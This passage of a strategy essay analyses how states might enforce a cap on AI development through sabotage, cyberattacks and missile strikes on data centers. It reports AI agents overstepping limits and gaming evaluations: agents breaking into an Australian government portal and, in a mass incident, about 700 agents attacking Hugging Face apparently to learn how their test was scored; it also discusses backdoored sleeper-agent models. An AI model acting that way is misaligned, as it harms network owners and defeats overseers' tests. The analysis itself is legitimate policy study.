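Suppose that using the AI in a military operation brings a gain of 100 if it works and a loss of 1,000 if a hidden fault makes it fail. The operation is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is below 100/1,100, or about 9%. A government that is 90% sure that its model has no such fault would therefore not use it. A believable rumor of an intrusion could raise enough doubt, even if the government never found a fault.

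Testing can reduce the doubt but may not remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave badly only when a cue appeared, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behavior. A developer who doesn't know what cue to look for will struggle to show that a model has none.

The argument is much weaker for an AI that does research. Engineers can test a new training method before they rely on it, whereas a commander can't test a war plan in advance. A breacher could therefore continue the recursion that the cap is supposed to prevent, even if it distrusted the model too much to use it in weapons.

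Sabotage could also endanger the enforcer. If it corrupts a model that goes on to design its own successors, the fault may pass to far more capable systems that nobody fully controls. A state that supports a cap because it fears losing control of AI could therefore make that outcome more likely. Attacks that stop a project's computers look safer in this respect than attacks that change what its model learns.

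### Threatening with a secret weapon

Enforcers hide their best cyberweapons because a rival that is shown a secret way into its data centers will close it. A government can test a missile publicly, by contrast, and still have the rest of its arsenal. The breacher therefore has to guess whether the hidden cyberweapons exist. A government with none can make the same boasts as one with many, so boasts alone shouldn't change that guess by much.

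This is awkward for MAIM, because Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, partly because a state that doesn't expect sabotage may mistake it for the start of something worse. A state can advertise general readiness fairly easily, for example by funding a large cyber command. But the breacher needs to judge whether the enforcer can get into one particular project, which the enforcer can't show.

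An enforcer can use up one cyberweapon to show that it can make others. In the two-step game, the breacher holds back only if it thinks the chance of an effective response exceeds two thirds. Suppose it first puts that chance at 40%. The enforcer then ruins a minor training run and privately admits it. The enforcer can't get in the same way again, but if the breacher now thinks there is a 75% chance that it will find another way, the threat works. The effect may not last, because the breacher has also learned where its defenses are weak.

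AI is changing how long software flaws stay secret. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that over 100,000 new software flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Repairs have sped up too. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any previous full year.

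If defenders have a 5% chance each month of finding and fixing a flaw that an enforcer is keeping secret, the flaw has a 54% chance of lasting a year. If AI raises the monthly chance to 15%, the flaw's chance of lasting a year falls to 14%. The enforcer then has to keep replacing its cyberweapons and may not know on the day of a breach which of them still work, so even its own leaders would find it hard to judge how strong their threat was.

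AI also helps attackers find new flaws, and fixing them can take much longer than finding them. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI had 217 marked as fixed, while the company had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. This delay probably favors the attacker against most targets. But a leading AI project has some of the best tools for finding its own flaws, and a recursion would keep improving them. Sabotage may therefore work best at the start of a breach, when the evidence is weakest. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

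### Can anonymous sabotage enforce a cap?

Wildeford and Delaney object that victims of sabotage may never learn whom to blame, since an attacker could use AI to imitate another country's hackers, down to their coding style. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage deters no matter who is behind it, which is plausible for deterrence by denial.

A cap is different, because the penalty has to depend on whether the state broke it. Suppose a breach brings 100 if it succeeds and costs 50 if saboteurs ruin it, and that the chance of sabotage is 70%. Breaking the cap is then worth

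0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5

and a state that feels safe while it complies will comply. Now suppose that unknown attackers also hit 20% of the projects that keep the cap, at the same cost of 50. Compliance is then worth −10, so the state does better to break the cap. The danger to breachers is the same as before, but compliance no longer buys enough safety.

Iran took months to recognize Stuxnet as sabotage. According to RTÉ, Iranian scientists at first blamed the broken centrifuges on faulty equipment, poor quality control or design flaws. During those months Stuxnet may have slowed Iran's enrichment, but it could hardly have persuaded the country's leaders that enrichment brought retaliation.

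Hendrycks and Khoja's reply could still hold if the breacher saw that every forbidden project failed while every permitted one ran smoothly. But few states can build frontier AI, and a cap can't survive many breaches, so there may never be enough cases to show a pattern. The enforcer could make the point sooner by privately telling the breacher's leaders which limit they had broken, while denying everything in public. It could then no longer deny the attack to the government most likely to retaliate, but that government could back down without being humiliated at home.

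### AI agents that break in without orders

Since 2026, possible attackers have included AI systems that nobody told to attack. On June 18 of that year, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal while researching public spending on medicines, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* reports that the agent reached both public and nonpublic data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach three months later, while Australia was still investigating whether the agent had entered other government systems.

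*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) describes this as one of a series of incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's software unexpectedly broke into outside networks during internal testing. The largest was in July, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to learn how their test was being scored. In the Anthropic incidents, the company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

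In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert writes that the Australian case was the first to raise the prospect of AI systems causing hostile actions without a political decision behind them. But Wildeford and Delaney had already asked whom a state should punish when a swarm of AI agents with no clear operator attacks it. The incidents of 2026 make their question much less hypothetical.

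Australia is an American ally, and Albanese dealt with the breach by speaking to OpenAI. If a similar agent got into the network of a Chinese AI developer a month after Washington had accused Beijing of breaking a cap, Chinese investigators would see a skilled intrusion from American servers into the project that Washington had threatened. American officials could truthfully say that nobody had ordered it, but they would say the same if somebody had. They might not know the truth themselves, since an AI company can take weeks to work out what its agents did. Beijing would probably have to decide how to respond before then.

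The same incidents also give a guilty state an excuse. Before 2026, a government that blamed an attack on a runaway AI would have sounded ridiculous, but now it can point to several real cases. A victim that knows this may stop believing the excuse even when it is true. An enforcer that relies on covert sabotage therefore has a strong interest in keeping its own country's AI agents out of its rival's networks.

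### The Chinese ship

The near miss in Biddle's headline was not a cyberattack, and no AI was acting on its own. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that it took place in the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarizes their account:

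1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
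4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board.
5. Officials looked more closely at the evidence, discovered the mistake and called off the operation.

CNN relied on four people familiar with the episode and could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to its questions. One source said the episode "almost started a war," which is possible but may be too strong. In 1993 Washington wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection in Saudi Arabia found none, and the dispute ended with angry statements from Beijing. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than that inspection, but would not necessarily have led to fighting.

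The third step is the most worrying for an enforcer. The familiar format apparently made a chatbot's guess look like ordinary intelligence, and Schuler notes that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for checking AI-generated information. If a second agency had read the report and agreed with it, leaders might have thought they had two sources when they had one. Evidence that a rival has started a recursion would be more technical than a ship's manifest, and analysts would be at least as tempted to let AI interpret it.

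In August, Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, warned that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). Months earlier, his own command had produced a false report without any enemy involvement, and officials caught the error while a boarding party was still getting ready. A government with a cyberattack already prepared against a suspected breacher could launch it within minutes of reading a similar report.

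## Physical attacks on data centers and chip plants

If hackers can't get into a project, or can't disrupt it for long, an enforcer could destroy its chips with missiles or drones. This should delay the project longer than hacking would, because a developer can restore a corrupted model from a saved copy but has to replace a destroyed data center. The length of the delay depends on how fast the developer can rebuild. The most detailed estimate, discussed below, is roughly one to five years, and no more than three if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence.

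### The attacks on Gulf data centers in 2026

Iran showed in 2026 that a data center is easy to damage and slow to repair. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, Iran fired missiles and drones at American bases and civilian infrastructure across the Middle East. According to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, these attacks struck three Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, disrupting banks and payment platforms. An attack a month later damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai. Iran then declared 18 large technology companies legitimate military targets.

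AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of data centers kept apart so that a failure in one leaves the others running. On September 15, about six months after the strikes, the company gave up on restoring anything held only in one of its three UAE zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Bahrain region was also effectively offline. *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the first strikes hit one facility there. But *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones, more than AWS had designed its backup arrangements to withstand. Customers had to move their work to other regions.

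Six months is as long as the whole recursion in many of the earlier examples, so these attacks support the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that AI depends on buildings nobody can properly defend. But a training site may be repaired sooner. Amazon had little reason to hurry back to a war zone when it could serve its customers from elsewhere, whereas a government in the middle of a recursion would repair what it could as fast as possible.

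Other differences make a training site look more fragile. A rack of AI chips can draw over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary servers, so the site depends more heavily on its power and cooling equipment. A bank can rent ordinary servers in another region within days, but a developer that loses 100,000 AI chips may not find anyone with that many to spare. But permanent data loss, which hurt AWS customers most, would matter less to an AI developer that keeps copies of its models in several places.

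The Gulf sites were also within easy reach of Iranian drones, whereas most American and Chinese data centers are inside their own countries, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks, according to the Modern War Institute's article. The Gulf attacks are good evidence of what happens to a data center after a drone gets through, but much weaker evidence of how hard it would be to hit one in Texas or Inner Mongolia, or how a national AI program would cope with losing several.

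### How fast new chips replace old ones

A country that is building data centers quickly will soon own far more chips than it has today, and an attack can only destroy the ones that exist. Suppose that computing power doubles every seven months, the pace used earlier, and that sites under construction still open on schedule after an attack. Suppose also, as before, that research speeds up in proportion to computing power. The results are then:

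| Share of chips destroyed | Time to regain the old total | Delay to a 6-month project | Delay to a 24-month project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| 90% | 6.5 months | 4 months | 2 months |

A strike that destroys 90% of the country's chips sets it back by only a few months. Longer projects are delayed less because they do most of their work on chips made after the strike. Two years after the strike, the country has 92% of the computing power it would have had otherwise.

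An embargo does the opposite, hardly affecting a fast project but delaying a slow one by years. Strikes and embargoes therefore work much better together than apart. An embargo alone delays the six-month project by about two months, and a 90% strike alone delays it by four. With both, the project is left with a tenth of its original chips and takes almost seven years.

### A model of three kinds of strike

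A quantitative model published on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post their work, examines this in more detail. It starts from three inputs:

- a forecast of how fast the world's AI computing power will grow
- estimates of how much of it the United States and China have, and how much of that is in large sites
- a model of software progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which more computing power leads to better algorithms

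China starts with about 14% of the world's computing power. The model lowers this to 9% by the time of the strike, assuming Washington has partly closed off imports, smuggling and rentals by then.

The inputs combine into effective compute, the amount of calculation adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. A new algorithm that needs half as many operations to reach the same performance doubles effective compute without any new chips. The model estimates when a country would have enough effective compute for a milestone such as superintelligence. It then repeats the estimate without the chips an attack would destroy, and the difference between the two dates is the delay.

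| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The largest data centers, with 50–90% of existing computing power | New construction soon makes up the loss |
| Minimal | Chip plants | The delay can be nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Data centers and chip plants together | The longest possible delay barely grows, but later attacks still work fairly well |
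| Maximal | The same, followed by 90% of all new computing power every month | The delay is much longer, because few chips get made and most of those don't survive |

Chip plants are valuable targets because there are so few of them. The world's most advanced chip factories and the plants that package their chips number ten or fewer in total, and destroying them would probably eliminate more than 90% of new AI computing power for years. But if a country already has nearly all the chips it needs for superintelligence, cutting off the supply does little, so the attacker has to strike the data centers. In the medium scenario, the attacker strikes both the plants and the data centers, because a country that has lost its old chips depends more on new ones.

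No scenario delays superintelligence by more than three years if the attack comes in the last year of development. A government that wants to prevent superintelligence permanently would have to keep attacking. A three-year delay could still deter a breach, depending on what the breaching state wants. If a state breaks the cap to gain a six-month lead and an attack then sets it back two years, it ends up a year and a half behind a rival of equal strength whose data centers survived. A state that only cares about having superintelligence eventually would be harder to deter, because the same attack would only delay it and cost it money.

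### Giving the surviving chips to one project

After an attack, a government could take over the surviving chips and give them to its leading developer. The strike model assumes that this developer gets 90% of the surviving chips and 90% of those built later, and stops using any of them to serve customers. Together, these changes nearly cancel the effect of a medium strike.

The earlier example of a project that runs on a quarter of its country's AI chips shows why. If an attack destroys half the country's chips, the project can take control of 90% of the rest. That would give it 45% of the original total, almost twice what it had before the attack. The enforcer would have to destroy more than 72% of the country's chips to leave the project with fewer than it had before.

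Weak attacks can therefore backfire. In the model, an attack on chip plants alone can leave the leading developer with more computing power than it would have had without the attack. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan, meant to cut off American AI companies' supply of chips, might instead convince Washington to pool the country's existing chips.

A government can use this defense only once. If it has already put most of its chips into a secret recursion, it has no civilian reserve left to commandeer, so an attack would do more lasting damage. If the government would have taken over the chips anyway, the attack didn't cause the takeover, and the enforcer shouldn't count the takeover as a drawback of attacking.

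### Will the breacher keep building?

The model also assumes that the breacher keeps building at its planned pace regardless of cost. Private companies might not, because investors and insurers are reluctant to back billion-dollar buildings that a foreign military has started to bomb. If construction slowed so that computing power doubled every 14 months instead of every 7, a 90% strike would delay the six-month project by about eight and a half months, more than twice the delay at the planned pace.

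The Gulf attacks offer a little evidence on whether strikes deter investors. The Modern War Institute's article finds that they haven't completely scared off investors in the region, and that the Saudi and Omani governments are committing to data centers that will use several gigawatts each. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026, but most of that money was never going to the Gulf, and losing a few sites there is very different from losing dozens at home. A government could also fund construction itself, and probably would if the project were important enough for a rival to bomb.

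Better algorithms also help the breacher recover, because an attack can't destroy what researchers have learned. A country left with a tenth of its chips gets back to its old level of effective compute once its software is ten times as efficient. If efficiency doubles every six months, that takes 20 months, even with no new chips. In practice it would take longer because developers need chips to test their ideas, so the strike model ties software progress to computing power.

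If a site the size of Horinger survived an attack, Kaplan's figures suggest that the breacher could use it to train most of the Claude models released in 2026 within about five weeks each. A full recursion would take far more computing power, but the amount needed is likely to keep falling. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that deterrence can slow AI progress but probably can't stop it permanently, because better chips, algorithms and ways to train a model across scattered computers will eventually make huge data centers unnecessary.

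### Dozens of targets

A strike on a country's AI program would be a large military operation. By the strike model's conservative count, the attacker would have to hit several dozen targets, including data centers on the rival's mainland and the plants that supply them. Each target might need several successful hits, because a single data center campus can have many separate halls and grid connections.

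Few attackers would destroy every site they targeted. If the breacher has 40 equally large sites and each attack has a 90% chance of success, 4 sites survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 40 is under 2%. If the chance of success is only 70%, about 12 sites survive. The breacher's leading project could then use 90% of the surviving chips, which would give it 27% of the original total, slightly more than the quarter it had before the attack.

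If the strike model is roughly right, hitting a few data centers (the fourth rung of the MAIM escalation ladder) would delay a large country very little, and an enforcer that wants a delay of years would have to go straight to the large-scale attacks of the fifth rung.

Such an attack would be extremely difficult for the United States and close to impossible for China. China would have more targets to hit, because the United States has so much more computing power, and China's military is less able to fight far from home. Destroying Taiwan's chip plants would also cut off the Nvidia chips that China imports or smuggles. If the United States then retaliated in kind, China would end up further behind than before.

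Washington also has a peaceful substitute for bombing chip plants, since its export controls already keep many advanced chips out of China. Beijing has nothing comparable, because a rare-earth cutoff would take months or years to affect American data centers. Physical attacks therefore have the same weakness as matching breakout, which is that they threaten China much more than the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites both countries' nuclear weapons as a reason to doubt that either would bomb the other's data centers.

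### The best time to strike comes too early

An early attack does the most damage. The rival has fewer data centers to hit, and most of the chips it will need have not been made yet, so destroying the chip plants delays it by years. But at that stage, nobody can show that the rival is building superintelligence, or even that superintelligence is possible. By the time a government has convincing evidence, the rival has installed most of its chips.

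Suppose an enforcer values each year of delay to a real breach at 100, and delaying an innocent project at nothing.

| Timing of the attack | Delay | Chance that the project is a real breach | Expected harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5 years | 10% | 50 |
| Midway | 3 years | 50% | 150 |
| Late | 1.5 years | 90% | 135 |

If attacking would cost the enforcer 140, it should attack only in the middle period. If attacking would cost 200, the enforcer should never attack, even though it ends up almost certain that the breach is real. A rival that can do the same calculation knows this from the start.

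A cap on computing power could ease the dilemma, because it would forbid building the chip plants or data centers themselves. The enforcer would then have evidence of a breach while an attack could still do the most good. But it would have to bomb a half-built factory that might only ever have made chips for cars, and persuade its allies that the attack was proportionate.

Governments have reason to think about timing before a crisis. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also warns that AGI may not arrive at a distinct or observable moment. If it doesn't, even the "late" row of the table might come with much less than 90% certainty.

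The delay from an attack may also be less useful than a delay achieved in other ways. A country that has just lost its data centers will probably move its AI work into protected military sites and concentrate on capabilities that would help it survive the next attack. It is unlikely to spend the extra two years cooperating on safety. The enforcer could use the delay to demand inspections, but a government that accepts inspectors because it fears more missiles has a strong reason to deceive them.

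### Burying and scattering data centers

A state that expects an attack could build its data centers underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this makes construction take three to five times as long, so buildings like those at Horinger might take six to ten years instead of two. That is too slow for a state that hopes to finish a recursion in the next year or two, and rivals would probably see the digging in satellite images long before the chips arrived.

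Some governments may think burying data centers is worth the wait. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering underground data centers after the Iranian strikes. Even a deep one needs outside electricity and a way to get rid of its heat, so an enforcer could shut it down by hitting equipment on the surface. But the chips would survive, and the owner could restart them after repairing the power and cooling, which would set the owner back weeks or months rather than years.

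Spreading the chips over many sites is cheaper. Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, urge governments to prioritize geographic dispersion and to stop treating data center protection as only a cybersecurity problem. But the industry is concentrating chips at large sites. Developers plan an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana, and the Modern War Institute's article says much of the economy could come to depend on a few dozen such campuses.

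How much a breacher loses by dispersing its chips depends on what it uses them for. The chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, so long distances between them slow the work. A recursion also involves thousands of AIs doing research more or less independently, and those could run in many smaller data centers with little loss. The activity that a cap is most likely to forbid may therefore be easier to disperse than ordinary training.

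Dispersal also makes a cap harder to verify. Inspectors can count the chips in 5 large sites much more easily than in 200 small ones, and a state that scatters its chips because it fears an attack looks like one hiding a breach. The proposed agreement not to fortify data centers would probably have to limit dispersal too, which would be difficult because companies have commercial reasons to build in many places.

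### When only missiles are left

Physical attacks become more tempting as the alternatives get weaker. *Against racing to AGI* describes how this might happen. A state-backed AI project would have much better security than today's companies, and could use large numbers of AIs to find and fix flaws in its software. Better surveillance would hinder spies and disloyal staff. If the project became very hard to sabotage, its rivals could threaten it only with missiles.

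An enforcer in this position has to choose between tolerating a possible breach and bombing another country. It may also have to decide on poor evidence, because security that keeps out hackers also keeps out spies. In the paper's example, a state fires missiles at a data center to keep its threat of retaliation believable. It wrongly believes that a rival is training its most advanced model there, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work.

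This could happen even if only one state lost its cyberweapons. If the United States could still hack Chinese projects but China could no longer hack American ones, only Beijing would have to rely on missiles, and it would find a successful strike harder than Washington would. A threat may be most likely to lead to war by mistake when the government making it has no other options and carrying it out wouldn't delay the breacher for long.

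An open race to AGI would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and the paper leaves open whether that risk is greater than the risk from deterrence, so it doesn't conclude that states should give up on deterrence. Its argument gives both sides a reason to want AI projects to remain somewhat vulnerable to sabotage. Making a project impossible to hack would make it safer from thieves and terrorists, but might lead a rival to attack it with missiles instead.

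## Whether a state would carry out a threat that could start a war

Attacking a nuclear-armed rival's AI project could start a war that harms the enforcer far more than the breach would have. The strategist Daniel Ellsberg explained in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture he first gave in 1959, that carrying out a threat usually hurts the side that made it, so the other side has reason to doubt it. But the threat only has to be plausible enough that complying looks better than resisting.

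### How much risk of war an enforcer would accept

In the two-step game, K covered everything the enforcer loses by responding. To see what the danger of war does to its will, split K into a direct cost k, such as lost trade, and a chance q that the response starts a war in which the enforcer loses W. Call the harm from an unanswered breach D, and the share of that harm the response averts s. The enforcer gains by responding only if

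q < (sD − k) / W.

With k at 5 and W at 1,000, the highest chance of war it would accept is:

| Harm from an unanswered breach (D) | Response averts 30% | Response averts 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 29.5% | 79.5% |

A response that only delays the breacher is therefore less credible as well as less useful. If missile strikes would set a project back by a year or two, much of the harm would still arrive later, so s is low. The breacher can work out that its rival would accept very little risk of war to launch them. Doubt about whether a breach occurred also lowers the risk an enforcer would accept. When D is 100, an enforcer that is only half sure of a breach would accept a 3.5% chance of war for the more effective response, compared with 7.5% if it were certain.

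Ignoring a breach can also lead to war. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider whether a state might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI as well as to deny them to a rival. The enforcer should therefore include in q only the risk that its response adds. If ignoring a breach carries a 4% chance of war and responding carries a 9% chance, q is 5%.

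### Threats that leave something to chance

Few leaders would deliberately start a nuclear war over a data center, and their rivals know this. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling proposed a way to make threats credible anyway. The threatener does something that might lead to war through a false alarm, a misreading or panic, rather than promising to start one. Its message is "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure."

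A threat to do something that might start a war can be credible even when nobody wants a war, because no one fully controls whether war follows. A government that threatens certain war has to fight or back down if its rival goes ahead. If it threatens a one-in-twenty chance of war instead, it can carry out the threat and still have a 95% chance of avoiding war. Avoiding war doesn't discredit the threat, because that is the likely outcome even when the risk is real.

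To create this risk, a government has to act in ways that leave everyone less sure of staying in control, for example by using a new kind of weapon or widening the area of a conflict. Announcing the risk isn't enough, which Schelling illustrates with a joke about a government telling its enemy that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today.

Sabotage or missile strikes in a dispute over an AI cap would hurt the breacher both through the damage itself and through the danger of a larger war. Even an attack that barely slows the project might therefore persuade the breacher to stop, which would avert nearly all the harm from the breach. On this view, weak responses look more credible than the table suggests, provided that the breacher is frightened enough.

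After a breach, the enforcer has to make its rival stop something, which is harder than keeping it from starting, because the enforcer has to be the one who threatens to take the step that could start a war. Schelling observes that threats of this kind often work by inflicting the punishment until the other side complies. Someone who says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both" won't be believed, but someone who starts rocking the boat might be. The equivalent for states would be to expose both sides to, say, a 1% risk of disaster for every week that the rival refuses to comply.

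Karl Mueller of RAND, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), assumes that wars don't begin by accident and considers the historical evidence for this strong. If he is right, the real chance of war may be well below 1% a week. That would make it safer for a state to take steps that risk war, but a breacher that agreed with him would have less reason to stop. Pauly and McDermott, writing in *International Security*, argue that chance gives a state leverage only through its effect on the people who face it, and that people differ in their tolerance for risk and their self-control. The same 1% might therefore frighten some leaders and not others.

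### A breach that gains value every week

Schelling's method has a deadline when applied to an intelligence recursion. Suppose a recursion takes 26 weeks, and the breacher would gain 100 from superintelligence and lose 1,000 in a war. The breacher will accept a total chance of war of up to 10%. If the enforcer creates a 1% risk of war each week until the breacher stops or finishes, whether the breacher stops depends on when the enforcer begins.

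| Weeks left when the pressure begins | Chance of war before the project finishes | What the breacher does |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 23% | Stops |
| 16 | 15% | Stops |
| 10 | 9.6% | Continues |
| 6 | 5.9% | Continues |

The 20-week response in the earlier example would come too late, because it would leave only six weeks. The enforcer could raise the risk to 1.8% a week, which makes the total over those six weeks just over 10%. But if the breacher holds out for one week, the remaining risk falls to 8.7%, and it no longer has a reason to stop.

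Schelling imagines a black box that might set off a war on any given day and keeps running until the other side complies. A state that breaches a cap could also escape the danger by building superintelligence, after which its rival may no longer be able to threaten it. As the project nears completion, the state has less danger left to face and is closer to its goal. An enforcer that wants to use the shared risk of war to stop recursive self-improvement should therefore start early, even though that is when it is least sure that a breach has happened.

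The enforcer is also exposed to any risk of war it creates. Schelling warns that too large a threat can defeat its own purpose, because war may start before the rival has had time to comply. The breacher might shut down a recursion in an hour, but proving that it had done so could take much longer. If inspectors need 12 weeks to confirm the shutdown and the enforcer keeps up the 1% weekly risk until then, the total chance of war is 11%. That is more than the 9.5% the enforcer would accept for a response that averted all the harm, even though the breacher gave in on the first day.

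### Force and the risk of escalation

In the standard theory, a nuclear crisis is a contest of resolve in which military strength matters little. Robert Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, points out that theorists largely assume this, and that it does not seem to fit some real crises. In those crises, leaders who used more military power also ran more risk. Powell includes this trade-off in a formal model of brinkmanship.

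An enforcer choosing among three responses shows how the trade-off works. D, k and W are again 100, 5 and 1,000.

| Response | Harm averted | Chance of war | Value to the enforcer | Value if the risks double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 20% | 0.4% | 11 | 7 |
| Medium | 50% | 2% | 25 | 5 |
| Heavy | 80% | 4% | 35 | −5 |

The enforcer would choose the heavy response at first, but if each response were twice as dangerous, it would choose the light one.

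Powell finds that a challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to have the stronger resolve. In an attack on a breacher's data centers, the enforcer is the challenger, and the breacher is defending its own territory. The more determined the breacher seems, the less force the enforcer is likely to use, and the less the attack will delay the breacher. Looking determined therefore helps a breacher even if it doesn't prevent an attack.

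*Threading the Needle* (2025) examines when limited conventional threats succeed against nuclear-armed states. One condition is that the attacker has an option that works militarily without escalating the conflict further than it wants. Missile strikes on a large country's AI projects probably don't meet this condition, because a few strikes would achieve little and an attack on dozens of sites would look like the start of a general war. Cyberattacks may avoid unwanted escalation, but if they delay a project by only a few weeks, they hardly count as a military success.

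### Is seeking dominance an act of aggression?

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words describe a bid for total dominance, and that sabotaging the bid is self-defense. Most people don't see it that way yet, just as mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as governments understand the stakes.

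Mueller notes that international law may permit a war to forestall an imminent attack, but usually not one fought to stop a rival from growing stronger. A strike on an unfinished AI project would normally be the second kind. Wildeford and Delaney add that governments currently regard training an AI as legitimate and firing missiles at a data center as far outside acceptable behavior.

The enforcer would be in a stronger position if both sides had agreed to the cap. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, distinguishes preemptive strikes from threats that enforce compliance with known safety standards. He would reserve military threats for extreme cases, with milder penalties below them and a clear trigger for each. An enforcer that followed this plan could show that it had warned the breacher and tried other measures first.

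Winning the argument about aggression might lower q a little, since the breacher would find fewer allies and its own public might be less eager for revenge. But a justified war does as much damage as an unjustified one. Hendrycks and Khoja have a better argument that the enforcer would act, which is that D is large. They argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could dominate its rivals completely, which might be as bad for them as losing a war. If so, D is close to 1,000, and the enforcer would accept even a large chance of war to prevent that domination.

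Leaders would have to be very sure of this before acting on it. If the loss of 1,000 is only 10% likely rather than certain, D falls back to 100. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

The case for a very large D also assumes that a recursion can quickly turn a small lead into a huge one. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, instead expects superintelligence to emerge from a thousand small steps, at different speeds in different fields, with years between many discoveries and their practical use. On this view, no single step would give one country absolute power. If each step caused a harm of only 5, averting 80% of it would be worth 4, less than the direct cost of responding. An enforcer that judged each step separately would therefore not respond, even if responding carried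 no risk of war.

That forecast is less reassuring given METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Mazarr accepts that leaders who expect a sudden shift might act on that expectation even if it is wrong.

### If nuclear deterrence survives

In his essay in the collection, the political scientist James Fearon similarly argues that AI is unlikely to free any state from the danger of nuclear retaliation. North Korea has a tiny economy and only 7% as many people as the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it extremely dangerous to invade. It would remain so even if AI caused an economic boom in America or China.

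A state could escape retaliation only by destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or building a nearly perfect defense. To succeed with a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs, and thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success, let alone make it high.

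The defender can also make a first strike harder in many ways, such as adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks or moving missile submarines into large lakes that enemy forces can't reach. If the attacker built a missile shield, the defender could hide bombs inside the attacker's country in advance. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a rival's leaders, but he thinks nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems in such a world.

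If he is right, a breach is less frightening. An enforcer whose submarines still protect it might put D at 40 instead of 100, and would then accept at most a 2.7% chance of war for a response that averts 80% of the harm. The breacher would also gain less. If its gain falls from 100 to 40 and it still loses 50 if the enforcer responds, the formula from the two-step game puts the chance of a response needed to deter it at 44%, down from 67%. The enforcer is therefore less willing to respond, but a lower chance of response is enough to deter the breacher. Whether the cap becomes easier to enforce depends on which effect is larger.

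Nuclear weapons would also keep W high, because the breacher would have them too. Fearon compares past conflicts to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and nuclear crises to auctions in which each side bids by accepting more risk. In a nuclear crisis, caring more about the outcome can therefore matter as much as being stronger. A breacher that regards AI as the key to its future might accept more risk than an enforcer that expects to be safe either way.

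Fearon's argument addresses one of the two dangers in the MAIM proposal, that a rival will use superintelligence to dominate others. He says he has no considered view on the other, that AI systems will become a threat in their own right. Missile submarines may deter Beijing or Washington, but they might not deter an AI that nobody controls, because it might not care what they could destroy. An enforcer that mainly fears losing control of AI could therefore accept all of Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence and still put D very high.

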